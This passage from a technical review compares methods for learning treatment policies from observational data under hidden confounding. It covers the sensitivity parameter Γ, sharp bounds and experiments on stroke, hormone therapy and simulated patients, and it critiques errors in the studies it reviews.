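The later methods apply the averaging condition within each group. Hess and colleagues calculate the highest average loss that Γ allows for each kind of patient under each treatment. The worst weights are still b for the highest losses and a for the rest, but the cut-off is now fixed in advance at the Γ/(1 + Γ) quantile of losses within the group. At Γ = 4, the top fifth of losses get weight b. If the nominal weight is 2, b is 5 and a is 1.25, so the weights average exactly 2. A policy's worst-case loss is the average of these limits, weighted by how often the policy uses each treatment, so the worst weights don't have to be found again when the policy changes.

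The formula requires estimates of several quantities, including the nominal propensity, the quantile and the average loss on each side of the quantile. Errors in these estimates would normally affect the result directly. Hess and colleagues estimate the main part of that error and subtract it, which gives an estimator with the lowest possible variance in large samples. This doesn't tighten their finite-sample guarantee, whose last term is 1.43 for improvement over a baseline at Γ = 4, with the same C, δ and n as before.

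Jin and colleagues use a similar correction, called a doubly robust score. They estimate the quantities that go into the score on one part of the data and calculate scores for the patients in another part, so that no model is used to score the patients it was fitted to. The remaining error depends on products of the errors in these estimates. Roughly, with 10,000 patients each estimate can be off by nearly 0.1 instead of 0.01, because 0.1 times 0.1 is 0.01. This makes it possible to use random forests and other flexible models, and one can then search for the best policy with standard software. Their guarantee, like Kallus and Zhou's convergence result, concerns large samples.

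Both estimators assume that losses vary continuously, at least near the cut-off, but many medical outcomes, such as death within a year, don't vary continuously. The sharp limits still exist for such outcomes, but the analyst has to split tied patients at the cut-off, as was done to calculate the sharp figures for the 200-patient study.

Hess and colleagues claim sharp bounds for any number of treatments. Their proof takes the worst case separately for every kind of patient and every treatment, and it assumes that a single hidden confounder could produce all these worst cases at once. Jin and colleagues prove this assumption for two treatments but regard it as an open question for more, which seems the safer position.

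Hess and colleagues are also inconsistent about the older method, listing its bounds as not sharp in their comparison of methods but describing its regret interval as sharp in their supplement. The two-strata example shows that the bounds are not sharp.

Hess and colleagues make a more consequential mistake when they state that minimising worst-case regret is equivalent to minimising worst-case loss. In the 200-patient study at Γ = 4, the two targets lead to opposite decisions, as described earlier, and sharp limits only lower the worst-case loss without the drug from 9.53 to 9. Jin and colleagues correctly note that the two criteria can produce different policies when Γ is above 1. The same example refutes a further claim by Hess and colleagues, that with enough data minimising their bound also minimises the true loss, because minimising the bound here means giving everyone a harmful drug.

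The equivalence does hold for the regret bound that Hess and colleagues propose, but only because that bound is too crude. It subtracts the baseline's lowest possible loss from the new policy's highest possible loss. The amount subtracted is the same for every policy, so the ranking depends only on worst-case loss. If the new policy is the same as the baseline, "treat no one", the bound is 9 − 6 = 3, although a policy's regret against itself is always zero. Petrik and colleagues had warned of this flaw in 2016. Treating everyone has a bound of 7 − 6 = 1, so an analyst who minimises the bound will choose the drug. An analyst who changes policy only when the bound is negative will keep the baseline, and the guarantee still works for that analyst.

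Jin and colleagues provide a sharp bound that avoids the problem. For each group of similar patients, they find the range of average effects that Γ allows. They then assume the least favourable effect for any treatment the new policy adds, and the most favourable effect for any treatment it withdraws. Groups where the policy and the baseline agree add nothing to the regret, so the baseline's own regret is exactly zero. The best unrestricted policy departs from the baseline only in groups where the whole range lies on one side of zero. This bound is the best available target for an analyst who wants to do no worse than current practice.

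### Choosing Γ

All these guarantees depend on Γ, and a sharper bound doesn't help if the analyst sets Γ too low. Analysts most often choose Γ by comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. They leave one recorded variable, such as age, out of the propensity model and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. Kallus and Zhou suggest asking whether the records could be missing another variable with as much influence.

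Jin and colleagues apply this to Head Start, an American preschool programme for children from low-income families. For each variable, they take the 95th percentile of the change in odds across children. Gender gives 1.49, the mother's aptitude test score gives 2.55 and family income gives 3.6, so they set Γ to 3.6. The percentile is convenient, but the marginal sensitivity model requires the limit to hold for every child, and leaving out income changes the odds by a factor of more than 3.6 for some of them. The comparison is also little help with a combination of hidden factors, or with one that matters more than anything in the records. The 200-patient study, for instance, has no recorded variable to compare severity with.

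A negative control, which is an outcome that the treatment is known not to affect, can show that a value of Γ is too low. If treated and untreated patients still differ on it after weighting, Γ must be large enough to explain the difference. If the outcome in the 200-patient study had been one that the drug could not affect, the apparent reduction of 3.8 would have shown that Γ was at least 3.38. This check gives only a minimum for Γ, and the hidden factors that affect the control outcome may not be the ones that affect the outcome of interest.

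Random variation in who is offered a treatment can provide another benchmark. Jin and colleagues use an American job-training experiment that assigned eligibility at random, although about 23% of people did not follow their assignment. The random assignment gives limits on the effect of training without any assumption about Γ. For each value of Γ, they plot the share of people for whom the sensitivity model's lower limit is no higher than the experiment's, and they choose the smallest Γ at which this share reaches 80%. The 80% threshold is a judgement. The chosen Γ is 2.5 when the target is improvement over no training and 4.5 when it is worst-case welfare. The strength of confounding in a dataset can't depend on what the analyst wants to optimise, so the procedure seems to measure how cautious the analyst should be.

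An analyst can also avoid choosing a single value of Γ. Hess and colleagues describe a common practice of finding the smallest Γ at which the range of possible effects includes zero, and then asking whether confounding that strong is plausible. In the 200-patient study, that smallest Γ is 3.38. The true value is 4, so an analyst who thought 3.38 implausible would give everyone a harmful drug. Kallus and Zhou likewise expect decision-makers to compute policies for a range of values, which at least shows where the recommendation changes.

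Observational data cannot confirm that Γ is large enough. The two hospitals described earlier produce identical records, yet Γ is 1 at the hospital that tosses a coin and 4 at the one where doctors judge severity. Kallus and Zhou accept that even the assumption that some finite limit exists cannot be tested, and they advise choosing a larger Γ when in doubt.

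## What the experiments found

Real records contain only one outcome per patient, so researchers either test learned policies on simulated patients, for whom they know both outcomes, or learn policies from confounded records and test them on a randomised trial of the same treatment. Kallus and Zhou did both. Hess and colleagues later compared Kallus and Zhou's policy-learning method with their own.

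### Simulated patients

For the journal version, Kallus and Zhou generated 50 datasets of 200 patients, each with five recorded characteristics. The drug adds 2.5 to the loss, plus or minus an amount that varies between patients, so it helps some and harms others. The hidden factor is whether the drug would help, and it shifts every patient's odds of treatment as far as Γ allows, which makes this a severe test. The baseline policy treats no one. For comparison, they learned one policy by ordinary IPW and another with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates the treatment effect for each kind of patient. Both methods assume unconfoundedness.

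In the 2018 run of this simulation, the method behaves like IPW when Γ is close to 1 and does somewhat worse than the baseline of treating no one. As Γ rises, it does better than the baseline, and when Γ is very large it treats almost nobody, so its regret returns to zero. The budgeted variant does about as well when ρ is 0.2 or 0.3, and better when ρ is 0.5.

Both papers show these results as graphs, but a preprint from May 2018 gives a few numbers for a similar simulation. The best possible policy had a regret of −1.42. One method that ignored hidden confounding did harm, with a regret of +0.15. The causal forest also ignored it but reached −0.44, even though the data were designed to mislead such methods.

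It is unclear how much confounding the simulation contained. The formula that Kallus and Zhou print for the true propensity is actually for its inverse, the true weight. For a patient who would benefit and whose nominal propensity is one half, it gives 2.5, which cannot be a probability. Read as a weight, it implies a Γ of 1.5. The journal text agrees with that value, but the 2018 caption puts the logarithm of Γ at 1.5, which would make Γ about 4.5. The 2018 paper reports the best results at log Γ = 1.5 and presents this as consistent with how the data were made. If the formula is right, that consistency is a coincidence, because the method did best at about three times the true Γ.

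### A stroke trial with patients removed

The 2018 paper also uses data from 7,233 real patients in the International Stroke Trial. A third of them had received aspirin and high-dose heparin (a blood thinner), and the rest aspirin alone. Kallus and Zhou combined death, further strokes, side effects and recovery into a single loss. Heparin raised this loss by 0.13 on average, so giving nobody heparin is a good baseline policy.

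Kallus and Zhou created confounding by removing the 10% of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the 10% of aspirin-only patients with the best. This made heparin look better than it is. They learned policies from the remaining records, about 2,430 patients in each of ten random draws, and tested them on trial patients they had set aside.

With log Γ near 0.1, the method did about as well as IPW, and it improved as Γ rose. The budgeted variant did worse, unlike in the simulation. At log Γ between 0.3 and 0.5 (Γ between 1.35 and 1.65), the policy gave between 1% and 20% of patients a substantial chance of heparin. When log Γ was above 0.9 (Γ of about 2.5), it gave heparin to almost nobody, and any apparent improvement was based on five or six patients.

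Kallus and Zhou also had a score for each patient's risk of dying within six months, which they had kept out of the training data. The average score of the patients chosen for heparin rose with Γ over the middle range, so the policy was selecting sicker patients. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the method treats only those who stand to benefit. That goes too far, because a high risk of death doesn't show that heparin would help. It might help the patients at highest risk, but the review they cite found little benefit overall and a lack of evidence for that group.

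The improvement theorem may not apply to this test. If the removal left no heparin patients above some level of loss, then anyone who would have done that badly on heparin had no chance of appearing in the treated group, so their true propensity would be zero, which no finite Γ allows. The method's good results would then be encouraging evidence about how it performs when its assumption fails, but they would not test the guarantee.

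### Hormone therapy

The main case study in the journal version is on hormone replacement therapy, which relieves symptoms of menopause. The trial that contradicted the observational studies of heart disease was part of the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study alongside it. The usual explanation for the contradiction is healthy-user bias. Women who chose the therapy may also have exercised more and eaten better, habits that the records did not capture. But Kallus and Zhou note that confounding could also have made the therapy look less effective against menopausal symptoms than it was, because women with worse symptoms were more likely to get a prescription.

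Oestrogen may slow the early stages of artery disease in women who have recently reached menopause, yet worsen established plaques in older women, and the trial included few younger women. Some of the gap between the study and the trial may therefore reflect when women took the therapy rather than a hidden confounder. Raising Γ would not correct for this, because Γ limits only how strongly hidden factors affect who gets treated. The possible difference by age is a reason to personalise treatment, and the clinical guidelines that Kallus and Zhou cite recommend tailoring the therapy to each woman.

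They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 women in the trial, comparing combined oestrogen and progestin with no treatment. The outcome to minimise was systolic blood pressure plus λ for each treated woman, where λ is an assumed negative number representing the therapy's other benefits. They tried 15 values of λ between −0.5 and −1.5. The experiment uses real patients and treatment decisions, but it does not reproduce the mistake about heart disease, which was not part of the outcome.

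The table gives the regret on the trial data for five values of λ. Zero means no better or worse than treating no one.

| λ | Γ = 1.05 | Γ = 1.15 | Γ = 1.20 | Γ = 1.28 | Γ = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.57 | +0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.93 | +0.24 | −0.21 | −0.47 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| −1.21 | +0.08 | +0.48 | +0.14 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| −1.43 | −0.18 | −0.21 | +0.21 | +0.51 | 0.00 |
| −1.50 | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.30 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

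Kallus and Zhou highlight λ = −0.93, where the method works as they hoped. An analyst who assumes almost no confounding does harm, one who allows for a moderate amount finds an improvement, and one who allows for a lot treats nobody. The policies that improve on the baseline tend to select younger women, which fits the clinical account. At λ = −0.57, the therapy does more harm than good for most women, so a cautious analyst prevents harm. At λ = −1.50, the therapy is good for almost everyone, so a cautious analyst gives up a benefit of 0.37.

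The result at λ = −1.43 is harder to explain. The method's regret there was +0.51, which means that it selected women who, by the trial's estimate, were better off without the therapy. Kallus and Zhou say that when the therapy is good for nearly everyone, their method does worse than IPW because it treats fewer women. But treating fewer women can raise the regret no higher than zero if the method chooses them no worse than at random.

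The guarantee doesn't rule this out. It applies only if Γ covers the real confounding, and 1.28 may be too low. Raising Γ without reaching the true value can even make the policy worse. The method then treats only the women whose records suggest the largest benefit, and confounding may have exaggerated the benefit most for those women. The guarantee applies only to the population in the observational study, and the women in the trial may have differed from it. It also holds only up to sampling error, which can be large.

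The test may also be flawed. It estimates the regret of treating everyone by doubling each woman's outcome, adding the results for treated women, subtracting those for untreated women, and dividing by the number of women. The trial treated 50.2% of them. If blood pressure averaged 125, treating everyone would appear to have a regret of 2 × 125 × (0.502 − 0.498) = 1.0 even if the drug had no effect, which is more than any figure in the full results. Kallus and Zhou say their estimate is nearly equal to a normalised one, but that would be true only if they had first subtracted the average blood pressure or something close to it.

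The results are erratic. At Γ = 1.15, the regret is −0.24 for λ = −1.14, +0.48 for λ = −1.21 and −0.11 for λ = −1.29. Such small changes in λ should hardly matter, so either the search found very different policies or the estimates are noisy. The results have no standard errors, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure. At Γ = 1.15, the method improves on the baseline for ten of the 15 values of λ and does harm for three, but these tests are not independent because they all use the same women.

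To choose Γ, Kallus and Zhou looked at how much each recorded variable changed the odds of treatment, as described earlier. Apart from age and a few others, each changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 for most women. For the policy learned at each Γ, they then calculated the worst-case regret under stronger confounding. A policy learned at Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. One learned at Γ = 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if there was less confounding, so they favour 1.14.

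This check is useful because it needs only the observational data, but the chosen range is slightly too narrow. A factor of 0.8 requires a Γ of at least 1.25 (1/0.8), because the model applies the same limit to increases and decreases in the odds. The analyst must also assume that no hidden variable matters as much as age, though healthy habits might matter that much.

The method was also useful only over a narrow range of Γ. Once Γ reached about 1.65, the regret was within 0.1 of zero for every λ. In the Head Start study described earlier, Jin and colleagues set Γ to 3.6. An equally cautious analyst here would have recommended no treatment, whatever the bonus.

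### The comparison with a newer method

Hess and colleagues simulated patients with one recorded characteristic and a hidden factor, and varied the true Γ from 2 to 16. They gave both robust methods the correct Γ and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured regret against a randomised policy, so a regret of zero here means a policy did no better than assigning treatment by coin toss.

Their formula for the outcomes gives two further benchmarks. Treatment changes the loss by 2X + 2 − 4 sin(2X), where the recorded characteristic X is spread evenly between −2 and 2. On average, treatment raises the loss by 2, so treating no one gives an average loss 1.00 lower than assigning treatment by a fair coin toss. The best possible policy gives an average loss about 1.41 lower than the coin toss.

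| True Γ | Ordinary IPW | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.31 | −1.21 | −1.12 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.89 | −1.00 |
| 8 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.30 | −1.00 |

At Γ = 2 both robust methods do slightly worse than IPW, which is a reasonable trade-off for caution. From Γ = 4 onwards the newer method clearly outperforms the older one, whose regret drifts towards zero. Hess and colleagues attribute the drift to the older method returning to its baseline as Γ rises. That baseline must have been the coin toss, because the regret approaches 0 rather than −1.00.

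The older method would have scored −1.00 merely by falling back on "treat no one", the baseline that Kallus and Zhou normally use. That equals the newer method's result at Γ = 4 and is better than its result at every higher value. Much of the measured gap therefore comes from giving a poor baseline to a method designed to do no worse than its baseline. The value of a coin toss, like that of most other policies, depends on unobserved outcomes, so Hess and colleagues are mistaken when they defend it, for their test on real patients, as the only baseline whose value is known despite hidden confounding. Observational records are enough to estimate the average loss under the doctors' own decisions, and a randomised trial is enough to estimate the value of any policy based on recorded characteristics.

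The method should also return to the baseline when strong confounding could reverse every apparent benefit. In another test, Hess and colleagues fixed the true Γ at 7 and ran both methods with assumed values from 1 to 100. The older method improved up to 7 and then declined, while the newer one still did well at 100. But at 100 the data can hardly prove that any policy beats the baseline. The newer method minimises worst-case loss without requiring such proof, which happened to work well in this simulation.

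Some of the drift is a real fault, because the older method's loose bounds can lead it to reject improvements that the data support. The method also depends heavily on the estimated weights. When Hess and colleagues held the true Γ at 5 and increased the number of treatments, the propensities became harder to estimate and the older method fell back on its baseline, although the confounding was no stronger. Their experiments change the bound and the target at the same time, so separating the two effects would require comparing the older method with a sharp regret bound that uses the same baseline.

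Hess and colleagues also used the International Stroke Trial again, now with all four treatment groups and with survival time as the outcome. They removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted the blood pressure variable. Their method did best, at Γ = 24, and the older one again moved closer to the coin toss. However, if the four groups were equal in size, the removals changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of at most 3.1. The best setting was therefore about eight times as large as needed to account for the confounding, so the result is weak evidence that the method works because it models confounding correctly.

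Their last test uses data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of home visits for infants, with simulated outcomes. The older method has a regret of −0.02 even at Γ = 1, compared with −0.32 for IPW and −2.42 for the newer method. Caution can't explain the gap between the older method and IPW, because at Γ = 1 the two should choose much the same policy. The gap may be partly chance, since the reported margins, ±0.15 for both, only just touch. It may also come from how Hess and colleagues implemented the older method or searched for a policy. They describe it as using a single cut-off for the whole sample, as the 2018 version does, whereas the journal version uses one for each treatment group.

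The confounding in this test is also doubtful. Hess and colleagues say they removed 60% of the infants with below-average birth measurements from both the treated and the untreated group. Removing the same share from each group leaves the odds of treatment unchanged, so would not create confounding. Unless the description contains an error, the test mainly compares how well the methods learn from a small dataset, and the newer method has a large advantage in that comparison.
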